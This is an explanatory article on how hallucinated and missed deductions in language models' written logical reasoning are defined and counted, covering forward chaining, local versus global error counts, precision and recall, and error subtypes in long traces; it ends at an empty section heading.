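# Hallucinated and missed deductions in language models' chained logical reasoning

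## Facts, rules and a correct chain of deductions

In deductive reasoning, the conclusion must be true if the starting statements are true. When a user gives a large language model some facts and if-then rules, the model can write a chain of intermediate conclusions and then an answer. It makes a hallucinated deduction when it writes a conclusion that the facts and rules do not support, and a missed deduction when it fails to derive something that they prove. Vompa and Tammet (2026) use these terms in *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers*.

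Recognising either error requires knowing what a correct chain would contain. For ordinary prose that is often a matter of opinion, but for one restricted kind of logic a short program can compute it exactly.

### Facts, rules and queries

The logic uses propositions, which are statements that are either true or false, and each can be represented by a letter. A **fact** is a proposition that the problem states as true. A **rule** is an if-then statement with one or more premises and exactly one conclusion, written "if A₁ and A₂ and ... and Aₙ, then B". Logicians call such a rule a definite clause, which is a type of Horn clause. The **query** is the proposition that the reasoner must judge.

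Definite clauses cannot express "a or b", as Poole and Mackworth (2023) point out in *Artificial Intelligence 3e, Lecture 5.2*, but this restriction makes reasoning faster. Reasoning with unrestricted propositions is NP-complete, as Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022) note in *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, so every known method is very slow on some problems. With definite clauses, the work grows only in proportion to the size of the problem.

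Here is a small theory, meaning a set of facts and rules:

- Facts: a, b
- Rules: "a and b give c"; "c gives d"; "d and e give f"; "f gives g"; "b gives h"

A proposition is **provable** from the theory if it is one of the facts, or if it is the conclusion of a rule whose premises are all provable. The definition is recursive, but this causes no problem here because every proof must start from a or b.

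### Forward chaining

Forward chaining is the most direct way to find out what is provable. It starts from the facts, applies every rule whose premises are all known, adds the conclusions to the known facts, and repeats.

| Round | Known at the start | Rules that apply | New |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a, b | "a and b give c"; "b gives h" | c, h |
| 2 | a, b, c, h | "c gives d" | d |
| 3 | a, b, c, d, h | none | nothing |

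In round 1, the rule "c gives d" cannot apply yet because c was not known when the round began. In round 3, the rule "d and e give f" cannot apply because d is known but e is not. No fact supplies e and no rule concludes it, so f cannot be derived, and neither can g, which depends on f.

The final list, {a, b, c, d, h}, is the **closure** of the theory, meaning the facts plus everything the rules can derive from them. So d is provable and g is not. The process always stops because each rule can add its conclusion at most once, so a theory with five rules allows at most five additions. The order of the additions does not affect the result. The textbook version of the procedure, in *5.3 Propositional Definite Clauses*, adds one proposition at a time in any order and ends with the same set.

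### Soundness and completeness

So far "provable" refers only to a procedure. Judging that procedure requires an independent definition of what *follows* from a theory. A proposition follows if it is true in every possible situation in which all the facts and rules hold. A reasoner is **sound** if it derives only what follows, and **complete** if it derives everything that follows.

Forward chaining is both sound and complete. To show soundness, suppose it sometimes derived a proposition that did not follow from the theory, and consider the first such proposition it added. The premises used to derive it came earlier, so they do follow and are true in every situation the theory allows. The conclusion is false in at least one of those situations. The rule would then have true premises and a false conclusion there, which contradicts the assumption that all the rules hold.

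The proof of completeness uses the situation in which everything in the closure is true and everything else is false. In the example, a, b, c, d and h are true, and e, f and g are false. Every rule holds. The rule "d and e give f" holds because e is false, and "f gives g" holds because f is false. This situation satisfies the whole theory but makes g false, so g does not follow. The same construction works for any proposition outside any closure, so everything that follows from a theory must be in its closure.

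A reasoner can have one property without the other. Suppose someone works through the example but overlooks the rule "b gives h". They derive c and d and stop. Their work is sound because every line is correct, but it is incomplete because they missed h. Someone else treats "and" as "or", applying a rule as soon as any one of its premises is known. They derive c, d and h, but also f from d alone, and then g from f. Their work is complete because it includes everything that follows, but it is unsound because f and g don't follow. In the extreme cases, a reasoner who never goes beyond the given facts makes no false step, and one who asserts all eight letters misses nothing. A person or a model can also have both faults at once.

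The final answer may not show these mistakes. Both reasoners answer correctly when asked about d. When asked about g, the one who overlooked a rule is still right, but the careless one is wrong.

### Why "unprovable" takes different work

One path is enough to show that d is provable. Here, a and b give c, and c gives d, so a checker can ignore the other three rules.

No such path exists for g, and the absence of a path is harder to show. With forward chaining, the reasoner has to derive the whole closure, including the apparently irrelevant h, and then confirm that no remaining rule can apply. A single unexamined rule could change the answer. If the last rule had been "b gives e" instead of "b gives h", the reasoner would have derived e in round 1, f in round 3 and g in round 4.

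This asymmetry complicates any measure of how hard a problem is. For a provable query, the natural measure is the round in which forward chaining derives it. For an unprovable query, Vompa and Tammet use the last round that produces a new conclusion, and they call the combined measure **logical depth**. The facts a and b have depth 0, c and h have depth 1, and d has depth 2. The unprovable g also has depth 2, because round 2 is the last to produce a new conclusion.

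Zhang and colleagues had measured unprovable queries differently, by working backwards from the query and measuring how far the search gets before every attempted proof fails. The two measures can differ sharply. If the query is e, a backward search fails at once because no rule concludes e, while a forward search still goes through two productive rounds. Vompa and Tammet found that in random problems balanced by the backward measure, the unprovable ones were mostly shallow by the forward measure. A model could have used a problem's apparent complexity as a hint to its answer without doing any logic, so Vompa and Tammet balanced their own data by forward depth.

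"Unprovable" also does not mean "false". The theory contains no information against g. The textbook's later section, *5.7 Complete Knowledge Assumption*, makes the general point that definite clauses never entail that something is *not* the case. To conclude that g is false, one needs the closed-world assumption, which is that the theory already covers every way in which a proposition could be true. That may be reasonable for a railway timetable but is less so for a witness statement. Without this assumption, further information can only add conclusions. If e is added as a fact, f and g become provable, and c, d and h stay as they were.

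### Writing the chain down

A **chain of thought**, or trace, is the sequence of reasoning steps that a language model writes before its answer. Vompa and Tammet asked several openly available models to write theirs as forward chaining, in which the model names a rule, states the new fact, restates the list of known facts, and repeats this until the query appears or no rule applies. In a correct trace for the query g in the example, the model derives c, d and h in an order the rules allow, notes that nothing more follows, and answers "unprovable". For the query d, it can derive c, then d, and stop. It can omit h because the answer doesn't depend on it.

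The model produces this text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Most current language models are transformers, neural networks that pass text through a fixed stack of processing layers. *A Dialectic Pipeline for Improving LLM Robustness* (2026) describes how the network predicts the next token from the text so far, adds it to that text, and repeats. Each written step therefore becomes part of the input for later steps. Once "c" is in the trace, later steps can build on it as if the problem had stated it, and the same is true of a wrong step.

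One reason to write out the steps is that a model has a fixed number of layers. Zhang and colleagues worked out by hand parameters with which BERT, an early transformer, solves these problems perfectly up to depth 10. Its first layer parses the text, and each later layer carries out one round of forward chaining. A network that works this way runs out of layers if the chain is long enough. It could save layers by merging rules, for instance combining "a and b give c" with "c gives d" into "a and b give d", but Vompa and Tammet point out that the number of merged rules can grow exponentially when rules have several premises. Writing out the steps is another way around the limit, because each written conclusion adds to the facts that the next pass through the layers starts from.

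Writing out the steps can make a large difference in practice. Vompa and Tammet tested open models of about 30 billion parameters with and without a written chain of reasoning. On problems with a layered structure, accuracy without the chain fell to about 50%, or chance level, from depth 2 onwards. One of the models, Qwen 3, stayed above 90% when it wrote out its steps. The gap is not inherent to transformers, since adding layers closed it in small models that Vompa and Tammet trained for the task. With 128 layers, accuracy on layered problems up to depth 6, the deepest in training, was 100% without the written chain and 99.9% with it. At depths 7 to 12, the written chain kept an advantage, with 98.3% accuracy against 93.2%.

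### What each token can draw on

In each layer, an operation called attention lets a token's internal representation take in information from other tokens. A mask determines which tokens it can draw on.

Under a **causal mask**, each token can draw only on itself and the tokens before it. *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026) describes how the mask works. Attention computes a score for every pair of tokens, the mask replaces the score for every later token with minus infinity, and converting the scores into weights turns minus infinity into zero. The mask is needed because a model that learns by predicting the next word would learn nothing if it could look at that word and copy it.

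That reason does not apply to the user's problem statement, which the model does not need to predict. A **bidirectional prefix mask** therefore lets all tokens of the problem statement draw on one another, while the output remains causal. If the problem is p tokens long, token i may draw on token j when j comes no later than i or when both lie within the first p tokens. *Adapting Decoder-Based Language Models for Diverse Encoder Downstream Tasks* (2025) credits this arrangement to T5, an earlier transformer.

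Suppose the problem lists "c gives d" before "a and b give c". Under a causal mask, the tokens of "c gives d" cannot attend to the later rule that establishes c, so nothing computed at those tokens can reflect that d is provable. Vompa and Tammet place the query after all the facts and rules, so under a causal mask nothing computed at the earlier tokens can depend on the query either. A prefix mask removes both limits. Under either mask, the tokens of the trace can attend to the entire problem statement, but the masks differ in how much has already been computed at the problem's tokens when the model begins the trace. Vompa and Tammet trained models under both masks to compare the resulting errors.

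*Segment-Based Attention Masking for GPTs* (2024) reports that causal masks are the norm in text generation and that a few hours of further training can teach an existing causal model to use bidirectional attention on its prompt. Vompa and Tammet list conversations with many turns as an unsolved difficulty for their own mask, because the boundary between problem and output keeps moving.

### Why researchers use artificial problems

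A solver can compute the closure of five rules exactly, without a language model. Such problems are useful for testing models because a program can check every step of a trace as well as the final answer. This is harder with a legal argument or a medical history, where two careful readers may disagree about whether a step follows.

Vompa and Tammet use the format of SimpleLogic, a collection of problems by Zhang and colleagues. Each problem has between 5 and 30 propositions, rules with one to three premises, and a depth of at most 6. The propositions are English adjectives from a list of 150, in sentences such as "Alice is happy", but the rules don't depend on what the words mean. A rule may lead from "happy" to "complicated", for example, so outside knowledge is no use for supplying a missing step.

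Vompa and Tammet found that in randomly generated theories, the number of queries falls exponentially as proof depth increases, so a model trained on an unsorted sample would see mostly easy cases. They kept sampling until they had 50,000 problems for each combination of depth and answer, then tested the trained models on theories with up to 60 propositions and depths up to 12. They are cautious about applying the results to real-world domains, where the rules are seldom complete and someone has to decide what counts as a fact.

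## How hallucinated and missed deductions are defined and counted

In one sentence of an appendix, Vompa and Tammet define a hallucinated deduction as deriving a fact that the premises do not support, and a missed deduction as failing to derive a fact that is logically provable. They sort the errors in their models' written traces into these two categories and chart the results, but they do not state how they count the errors.

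Two careful people could apply these definitions to the same trace and get different totals. "The premises" might mean the facts and rules of the problem, or everything the model had written by the time it took the step. "Fails to derive" might cover every provable fact that is absent from the trace, including facts the model had no reason to write. The choice of interpretation can change which error appears more common.

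### Judging a step locally or globally

The small theory from the previous section has the facts a and b and the rules "a and b give c", "c gives d", "d and e give f", "f gives g" and "b gives h". Its closure is {a, b, c, d, h}. Suppose a model given the query g writes c, d, f, g and answers "provable".

Let F be the given facts, C the closure and s₁, s₂, ..., sₙ the model's steps. A **local** check tests each step against the given facts and all earlier steps. Step sᵢ is locally valid if some rule concludes sᵢ and has all its premises in F ∪ {s₁, ..., sᵢ₋₁}. A **global** check ignores the earlier steps and tests only whether the new fact is in the closure, so sᵢ is globally supported if sᵢ ∈ C.

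Steps c and d pass both checks. Step f fails both because its rule needs e, which the model never established, and f is not in the closure. Step g passes only the local check. The problem contains the rule "f gives g", and f is already in the trace, but g is outside the closure because f should never have been in the trace. The trace therefore has one hallucinated deduction by the local count and two by the global count.

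A step can also fail the local check even though its conclusion is in the closure. For the query d, a model might write only "a and b, so d". No single rule leads from a and b to d, but d is in the closure. The trace doesn't show whether the model worked out c without writing it or guessed.

| | In the closure | Outside the closure |
|---|---|---|
| **Locally valid** | correct step | inherited error |
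| **Locally invalid** | skipped step or lucky guess | fresh error |

A trace with no local errors also has no global errors. The first step outside the closure always fails the local check, because everything before it is in the closure, and a rule whose premises are all in the closure has its conclusion there too. A trace can have local errors without global ones, as "a and b, so d" shows. The local check is therefore the stricter test of whether a trace is free of errors, but it often gives a lower count when there are some, because it counts a mistake once however many later steps build on it.

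*Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners* (2022), a study of chains of thought in artificial logic problems, handles skipped steps by reporting more than one score. The strictest score accepts only atomic steps, which take one application of a rule. A more relaxed "skip" score also accepts valid steps that need more than one. A model that wrote "a and b, so d" would fail the strictest score but pass the skip score. The study also counts a sentence as incorrect if its parser cannot read it, so clumsy wording can add to the error count.

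A model can state a correct fact but give a wrong reason for it. A model that names its rules might write "h gives c, so c" when the problem contains no such rule. The fact c is still correct, because it is in the closure and another rule supports it locally. A program that checks only the facts will therefore miss the invented premise unless it also compares the cited rule with the rules of the problem. *LAMBADA* (2022), a paper on a method that reasons backwards from the goal, describes a model that gave the correct answer while relying on the rule "if someone chases the mouse then they see the squirrel", which was neither among the given rules nor derivable from them.

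### Errors that later steps inherit

Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues (2025), in *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs*, count a step as correct only if it is valid and its premises are correct. They work with mathematical word problems and link every step to its premises, the smallest set of earlier statements sufficient to verify it. They call a step with a fault of its own a native error, and a step that is valid in isolation but has at least one incorrect premise an accumulation error.

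Their procedure first identifies the premises of each step, then checks the step for faults, using only those premises to judge its logic. Finally, it relabels any valid step that depends on an incorrect one as an accumulation error. In the trace c, d, f, g, f would be a native error and g an accumulation error.

The difference grows with the length of the chain. If the theory also contained "g gives i", "i gives j" and "j gives k", a model that had wrongly derived f could then derive g, i, j and k without making another mistake. The local count would still be one, while the global count would be five. If Vompa and Tammet's charts use the global count, some of the hallucinations on deep problems may be consequences of the same few mistakes.

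The conclusion of an accumulation error can still be in the closure. Suppose the theory also had the rule "f gives h", and the model used it to derive h from its mistaken f. This is an accumulation error under Mukherjee and colleagues' definition because the premise is wrong, but the global check would not count it because b gives h anyway.

Other researchers treat the steps after an error differently. Mukherjee and colleagues note that earlier work only discarded every step after the first mistake. That avoids deciding how to count g, but it also hides any new and unrelated error that follows. *AudioProcessBench* (2026), a benchmark for reasoning about sound recordings, counts a later step as correct if it merely restates an error. If the step uses the error to advance the argument, it counts as incorrect and is assigned the original error's type. For example, if a model wrongly reports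 a dog's bark and then picks an answer because of it, both steps are counted as errors about whether a sound is present, and the second is not counted as a separate reasoning error.

Restatement also affects the count in written forward chaining. Once f is on the list of known facts, the model writes it again after every deduction. A program that counted every appearance in the text would count one bad deduction many times, so it has to count distinct facts.

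For the artificial problems, a program can find the possible premises of a step by looking up the rules that conclude it. In ordinary mathematical prose, a person or a model has to estimate them. Mukherjee and colleagues report that on grade-school word problems, the language model GPT-4o found 94% of the premises, and 86% of the premises it named were right. Any count of inherited errors in such material is therefore somewhat uncertain too.

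Even fresh errors tend to cluster. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) measured an error rate of 3.1% after a correct step and 8.9% after an incorrect one in tasks where the model has to keep track of a changing state. One mistake may cause the next, but errors in these tasks also become more common as the chain gets deeper, and a run of hard steps would produce clusters by itself. Whatever the cause, a thousand steps from fifty traces contain less information than a thousand unrelated steps, so estimates of uncertainty should treat the whole trace as the unit.

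Missed deductions can also be inherited from earlier ones, which is easier to overlook because the missing facts don't appear in the output. Suppose a model working on the query d writes h and then answers "unprovable". The only applicable rule it has left unused is "a and b give c", since "c gives d" can't be applied without c. The model missed one deduction on a local count and two, c and d, on a global count. Vompa and Tammet's wording, "a fact that is logically provable", points fairly clearly to the global count, but their wording for hallucinations is more open to interpretation.

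### Precision and recall

Precision and recall are standard measures for comparing a set of findings with a set of correct answers. Let D be the distinct facts that the model derives in its trace, and let P be the provable facts beyond those given, which is the closure minus F. Then

- precision = |D ∩ P| / |D|, the share of derived facts that are provable;
- recall = |D ∩ P| / |P|, the share of provable facts that the model derived.

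Hallucinated deductions, counted globally, lower precision. Missed deductions lower recall.

In the example, P is {c, d, h}. For the query g, two of the four derived facts in the trace c, d, f, g are in P, so precision is 2/4. P contains three facts, so recall is 2/3. For the query d, a model that writes c, stops and answers "unprovable" has a precision of 1/1, because its only deduction was right. Its recall is 1/3 over the closure, or 1/2 if the evaluator counts only c and d, the facts needed to settle the query.

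Precision and recall also depend on which steps the evaluator counts and how it combines traces. Counting the given facts a and b would give the trace for g a precision of 4/6 and a recall of 4/5, raising the model's scores for copying its input. Averaging the precisions of the two traces above, 2/4 and 1/1, gives 75%. Pooling their steps gives three correct deductions out of five, or 60%, because longer traces then have more weight. If a model writes no deductions, its precision is undefined because the formula divides by zero, so the evaluator has to either leave that trace out or give it a default score.

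Vompa and Tammet's paper comes closest to a counting rule in a separate reinforcement learning experiment. The model received 1 point for a correct final answer, plus 0.1 for each distinct proven fact on the reference path and minus 0.1 for each invalid fact. For the trace c, d, f, g, the correct steps would add 0.2. The penalty would be 0.2 if "invalid" means outside the closure, but 0.1 if it means the step itself breaks the rules. A true fact off the reference path would not change the reward. There is no explicit penalty for missing a fact, though the model forgoes the 0.1 if that fact is on the reference path.

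That is a training signal, though, and may differ from the rule used for the error charts. The definitions do not determine the exact rule, but the code is public and may contain it.

### When an unwritten fact counts as missed

A correct trace can leave out provable facts. In Vompa and Tammet's training data, a trace for a provable query ends as soon as it reaches the query, so a model that writes c, d for the query d has done exactly what it was trained to do. Its recall over the closure (c, d and h) is only 2/3, because it omits h.

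Comparing the model's trace with a reference trace only partly solves this, because the reference trace depends on the order of the rules. The program that writes the training traces scans the rules from left to right and takes the first one that yields something new. With the rules in the order given above, its trace for d is c, d. If "b gives h" came first, its trace would be h, c, d, and a model that wrote c, d would appear to have missed h, even though the logic of the problem is the same.

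A fairer measure for a provable query uses only the facts that the query depends on. For d, those facts are c and d, so the trace c, d has full recall. This works as long as there is only one proof. If the theory also had the rule "h gives d", a model could derive h and then d without mentioning c. An evaluator who required c would then count a missed deduction in a valid proof. *Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners* avoids this problem by accepting a proof if some path of valid steps leads from the premises to the conclusion. This definition allows invalid steps elsewhere in the proof, so it should not also be used to count hallucinations.

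Perhaps the simplest approach is to look for missed deductions on a provable query only if the trace ends without reaching the query. For an unprovable query, the whole closure is the natural standard for a model that chains forwards, but it is unfair to one that chains backwards. Such a model could write that g requires f, f requires e, and nothing supplies e. This completely justifies the answer "unprovable", but its recall is 0/3.

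### From step errors to answer errors

A model can answer wrongly by calling an unprovable query provable or a provable one unprovable. Final answers are much easier to collect than checked traces, so a false "provable" is a convenient but possibly unreliable sign of a hallucinated deduction, as is a false "unprovable" of a missed one.

If the model answers "provable" exactly when the query is among its given or derived facts, then the query itself is a hallucinated deduction whenever the model wrongly answers "provable", and a missed deduction whenever it wrongly answers "unprovable". But many step errors don't produce a wrong answer, as these traces for the example theory show.

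| Query | Trace | Answer | Derived, but outside the closure | In the closure, but not derived | Is the answer right? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| g | c, d, f, g | provable | f, g | h | no |
| d | c | unprovable | none | d, h | no |
| d | c, f, d | provable | f | h | yes |
| g | c, d | unprovable | none | h | yes |
| g | h, f | unprovable | f | c, d | yes |

The last model gets full marks for its answer even though it hallucinated f, missed c and d, and then failed to derive g from f.

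A wrong answer to a provable query must come from a missed deduction, because the model can go wrong only by failing to derive the query. If the query is unprovable, it has no valid derivation to miss, so a wrong answer must come from a hallucinated deduction. In both cases, counting wrong answers gives only a minimum. For example, the number of traces with a hallucinated deduction is at least the number of false "provable" answers, and it may be far higher.

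*LAMBADA* found that when a model of its time was prompted to reason step by step, its proofs were mostly wrong even when its answers were right. The researchers examined 50 correctly answered problems by hand and identified three main causes: invented rules or facts, misunderstandings of "and", and invalid derivations. The data also made it easier to answer correctly without a valid proof. In 9.2% of the problems that needed at least one deduction, some rule had the goal as its conclusion, and in 98.9% of those problems the goal was provable. A model could do well on them by noticing the matching rule and never checking its premises. In several cases the model invented a fact that settled the goal at once. Newer models are likely to make fewer such mistakes, but any model that makes them can still get correct answers on this data.

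An arithmetic example shows other ways for an error to disappear. *Empirical Investigation of Neural Symbolic Reasoning Strategies* (2023) gave a model the equations A=1, C=5+B, B=2+A and D=3+A and asked for C, which is 8. In one trace, the model wrote the incorrect equation B=2+D, then wrote the correct B=2+A and continued as if the error were not there. In other cases, a wrong assignment happened to lead back to the correct step, or the model gave a wrong value to a variable that wasn't needed for the answer.

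This assumes that the model's answer follows from its trace. If a model derives d and then writes "unprovable", it has made an error in its answer but not in its steps. An evaluator who infers missed deductions from the answer will count one that didn't happen.

The answers a test allows also matter. *ClosureBench* (Belardinelli, Corradini and Leonesi, 2026) presents the same facts, rule and target statement under different assumptions, and the model must answer "true", "false" or "unknown". If the problem neither states nor negates the target and no rules lead to it, the right answer is "false" under the closed-world assumption and "unknown" under the open-world one. A local closed-world assumption applies only to the predicates that the problem lists as complete.

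Under the open-world assumption, a model that answers "false" about g has drawn a conclusion that the premises do not support, much like a hallucinated deduction. Under the closed-world assumption, "false" is correct, and a model that answers "unknown" has failed to draw an available conclusion. The answer "unprovable" is correct under both assumptions.

### How the test can decide which error dominates

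Suppose a model wrongly answers "provable" on 10% of unprovable queries and "unprovable" on 10% of provable ones. On a test with 800 unprovable and 200 provable queries, it wrongly answers "provable" 80 times and "unprovable" 20 times, so it appears mainly to invent proofs. On a test with 200 unprovable and 800 provable queries, the counts are reversed, and the same model appears mainly to overlook proofs.

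Let p be the share of provable queries, α the rate of false "provable" answers among unprovable queries, and β the rate of false "unprovable" answers among provable ones. False "provable" answers outnumber false "unprovable" answers when α(1 − p) > βp. This reduces to α > β only when p = 1/2. In the subset of *LAMBADA*'s data where a rule concluded the goal, 98.9% of the goals were provable, so a thousand such problems would contain only about 11 unprovable goals that a model could wrongly accept.

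Vompa and Tammet evaluated their models on 500 problems for each combination of depth and answer, which removes this imbalance from the final answers but not from the steps, because traces for unprovable queries have to complete the closure and tend to be longer. If correct traces averaged 15 deductions for unprovable queries and 6 for provable ones, and a model hallucinated on 2% of the deductions it wrote for either kind, then over 100 queries of each kind it would produce 30 hallucinated deductions on the unprovable queries and 12 on the provable ones.

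The share of provable propositions in a theory also limits how many deductions a model can hallucinate or miss. For the layered problems on which Vompa and Tammet broke down the errors, the generator first labels each proposition true or false at random. It then writes rules that make all the true propositions provable and none of the false ones. Before any balancing by depth, about half the propositions are unprovable and could be hallucinated. The other half are provable and could be missed, except for those the problem gives as facts.

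Because of the stopping rule, one kind of error can also create the appearance of the other. A model working on the query g might jump straight to g and stop. It has made one hallucinated deduction, but an evaluator who compares the trace with the closure also counts three misses, c, d and h, even though the model stopped because it had reached its answer. The same counting rule can also penalize a model that makes no errors. If it answers ten queries about d, each time with the trace c, d, the evaluator records no hallucinations and ten misses, all of them h.

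The choice of denominator can affect the reported rates just as much. In an invented problem with 60 propositions, 5 are given, 30 more are provable and 25 are not. The query's only proof requires 11 derived facts, including the query itself. A model derives 15 facts, of which 10 are needed for the proof and 5 are not provable. It does not derive the query.

| What the evaluator counts | Result |
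|---|---|
| Hallucinated, as a share of derived facts | 5 of 15 (33%) |
| Hallucinated, as a share of unprovable propositions | 5 of 25 (20%) |
| Missed, as a share of all provable facts not given | 20 of 30 (67%) |
| Missed, as a share of the facts the query needs | 1 of 11 (9%) |

For the same trace, an evaluator who counts misses against the whole closure will report four misses for every hallucination, while one who counts only missed facts that were needed will report five hallucinations for every miss. Both reports are accurate. The ratio of errors in any single chart by Vompa and Tammet depends on the counting rule in the same way. Comparisons between their models are more reliable if the counting rule and the test problems stay the same, but a model that stops earlier or builds longer chains on its mistakes can still shift the ratio without reasoning any differently at the point where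 it first goes wrong.

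## Subtypes of each error in long reasoning traces, and what they cost

The traces discussed so far contain only facts that a model asserts. Models trained to reason at length also write assumptions, checks and retractions. In a puzzle about who lives in which house, a model may assume that Carol lives in house 4, derive a contradiction, drop the assumption and try house 6. Writing "Carol lives in house 4" is not an error as long as the model treats it as an assumption, even though it does not follow from the clues.

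*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) counts a step as an error if it applies an inference rule to a statement that is not a premise, an assumption still in force, or an earlier conclusion. So a model may use Carol's address while it explores that case, but not after it has closed the case. Lee, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) likewise argue in *ReasoningFlow* that false statements derived from a deliberate assumption need separate treatment. A program that only compared each line with the closure would count a correct proof by contradiction as a series of hallucinated deductions.

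Long traces also create new ways to miss a deduction, because a model can leave a line of thought unfinished or wrongly declare it hopeless. The table illustrates the main subtypes with the theory used above, which has the facts a and b and the rules "a and b give c", "c gives d", "d and e give f", "f gives g" and "b gives h".

| Error | Subtype | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated | Invented fact | The model treats e as given. |
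| Hallucinated | Invented rule | It derives e from h, though no rule links them. |
| Hallucinated | Missing premise | It derives f from d without having e. |
| Hallucinated | False verdict | It rechecks f and declares it proved. |
| Missed | Overlooked premise | It forgets the fact b and never derives c. |
| Missed | Abandoned branch | It notes that c would give d, turns to h and never comes back. |
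| Missed | Wrongly rejected hypothesis | It declares that c cannot hold, which closes the route to d. |
| Missed | Early stop | It derives h and answers "unprovable" while "a and b give c" still applies. |

### Missing premises, misreadings and invented rules

In *LogicGraph*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked models to find as many proofs as they could for 900 logic problems, each with between 2 and 19 proofs. They sort faulty steps into six types. In a "fact hallucination", the model uses a premise that the problem lacks. For example, a model told only that John visits the hospital adds that he has cancer. In an "insufficient premise" error, the model applies a rule using A alone when the rule needs both A and B. The other types are misreading a statement, ignoring one, applying a rule to the wrong case, and drawing a conclusion that does not follow from the cited premises.

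Most of the models seldom misread or invented input. Their errors were mainly invalid deductions and insufficient premises. Wu and colleagues suggest that when a model cannot find a valid chain, it makes up an intermediate step to reach the required conclusion. The task may encourage this, since it tells the model what to prove and asks for many proofs.

"Insufficient premise" covers two different faults. In one of their examples, a model drew a conclusion from two established facts without citing the rule that connects them, although the problem contained that rule. The conclusion was true, and only the written justification was incomplete. A model that derives f from d alone also gives an incomplete justification, but f is outside the closure. A count of insufficient premises therefore overstates the number of false conclusions.

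*JustLogic* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) examines wrong answers to a different test, in which a model must label a statement true, false or uncertain given a paragraph of premises. It describes four failure modes: contradicting an earlier step, choosing an argument form that does not fit, misapplying one that does, and misreading a sentence. OpenAI's o1, for instance, wrote that it could not state that R implies S, then drew a conclusion that required this invented rule.

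A misreading can produce either error. GPT-4o noted that the sentence "Some people mistakenly believe that most roses grow fairly rapidly" mentions a mistaken belief, but took it to leave open whether roses do grow rapidly instead of concluding that the belief is false. It therefore lost a premise and the deductions that depended on it. Chen and colleagues give examples of the four modes but no counts.

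With definite clauses, overlooking a premise can only cause misses, because removing a fact or rule never makes anything new provable. In puzzles with constraints, overlooking one can also cause hallucinated deductions, because a model may treat a move as allowed unless something forbids it. Given the numbers 4, 6, 8 and 10 and asked to make 24 using each once, one model computed 6 / (10 − 8) = 3 and then 3 × 8 = 24, overlooking that it had already used the 8. In its next check, the model noticed that the 4 was missing but not that the 8 appeared twice.

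Overlooked premises are also hard to find in a trace. Heyman and Zylberberg (2025), in *Reasoning Large Language Model Errors Arise from Hallucinating Critical Problem Features*, searched models' reasoning about graphs for connections that were not in the problem. They did not search for connections that the models forgot, because an absence is harder to detect in text.

### Language models as judges

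Researchers often use another language model to label these steps. Wu and colleagues compared such judges with human annotators, who were four of the paper's authors. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, given a reference solution, agreed with the annotators on 77% of steps and 71% of whole proofs. The best model judges agreed on about 87% and 84%. When DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp had no reference solution and only translated the steps into formal logic, leaving a theorem prover, Prover9, to check their validity, agreement rose to 99% and 95%.

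The judges made mistakes in both directions. They accepted the step with the uncited rule, apparently supplying the rule themselves. In another solution to the same problem, a model established that one of two things must be true and that each implied "not infected", then concluded "not infected" in a single step. DeepSeek rejected this valid step. Filling gaps lowers a judge's count of hallucinated deductions and rejecting compressed steps raises it, so the total can be roughly right even when many of the labels are wrong.

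There is some evidence that models judging whole answers lean towards accepting them. In *SLMJury* (2026), which tests small models as judges, about 60–65% of the three best judges' errors were wrong answers they accepted. That share also depends on how many wrong answers the judges saw.

### Tracking a search as a tree

*ARBOR* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also uses a language model only for translation. The wording of a step may not reveal whether it is premature or unsupported, because that depends on what the earlier steps have established. The system therefore rebuilds the state of the reasoning after every step. The language model, Qwen3.8-27B, first assigns each step one of seven operations and writes its content in a fixed notation, so that "Bob lives in the fifth house" and "house 5's name is Bob" become the same statement.

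| Operation | What the step does | Effect on the tree |
|---|---|---|
| Derive | states a new result | adds a node below the one it depends on |
| Assume | introduces a hypothesis | opens a branch |
| Verify | checks a result | records the verdict at that result's node |
| Prune | rejects a result or hypothesis | closes that node and everything below it |
| Confirm | commits to an answer | marks the answer's node as committed |
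| Restate | repeats a result | records the repetition |
| Meta | has no logical content ("Let me think") | none |

An ordinary program, the engine, then replays these operations to build the tree, and the same operations always produce the same tree. At each node, the engine stores the position reached: the houses filled in, the numbers still unused, or the facts that hold after the planned actions.

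Because the tasks are small and exactly defined, the engine can also run three tests, which Li and colleagues call oracles. The first checks whether a result follows from the current position and the rules of the problem. The second checks whether a correct solution is still reachable from a node, and the third checks whether a committed answer is correct and complete. Each error label is a condition on the step, the tree before it and the results of these tests.

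In one trace, the model had the numbers 1, 7, 8 and 12 and considered 12 × 2. It needed to make 2 from 1, 7 and 8, tried 7 − 1 = 6, wrote "Alternatively" and moved on to 12 − 8 = 4. The engine records a branch abandonment because the first idea would have worked (8 − 7 + 1 = 2). If 1, 7 and 8 could not have made 2, the switch would have been justified.

The traces came from Qwen3-8B, a small open reasoning model, on three tasks. ZebraLogic consists of puzzles about houses and their occupants, and each puzzle has one solution. In the 24 Game, the model combines four numbers to make 24. PlanBench asks for a sequence of actions, such as moving blocks, that reaches a goal. The model attempted each problem three times, which gave 11,718 traces after excluding the problems used for development.

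Four natural language processing researchers checked samples of the labels. They confirmed 78% of the steps that ARBOR had flagged as unsupported deductions, and 9% of those flagged by a process reward model, a network trained to score the correctness of individual steps. Of all the unsupported steps they confirmed, whichever method had found them, ARBOR had flagged 80% and the reward model 9%.

The gap is large, but the 78% comes from a small sample of 45 steps, which leaves a margin of error of roughly 12 percentage points either way. Only one person read each step. The 80% excludes errors that no method flagged. The reward model was also built for mathematics and had to flag the lowest-scoring 1 to 2% of steps in every trace, whether or not they were bad.

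The researchers confirmed a much smaller share of the labels for abandoned lines of thought, only 32%, slightly more than the 27% for a method that looks for words such as "alternatively". Some of the disagreement may be the readers' error, because the engine can compute whether an abandoned attempt would have worked, while readers can seldom tell from the text. Still, the figures for abandonment below are based on labels that the researchers mostly did not confirm.

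### What each subtype costs

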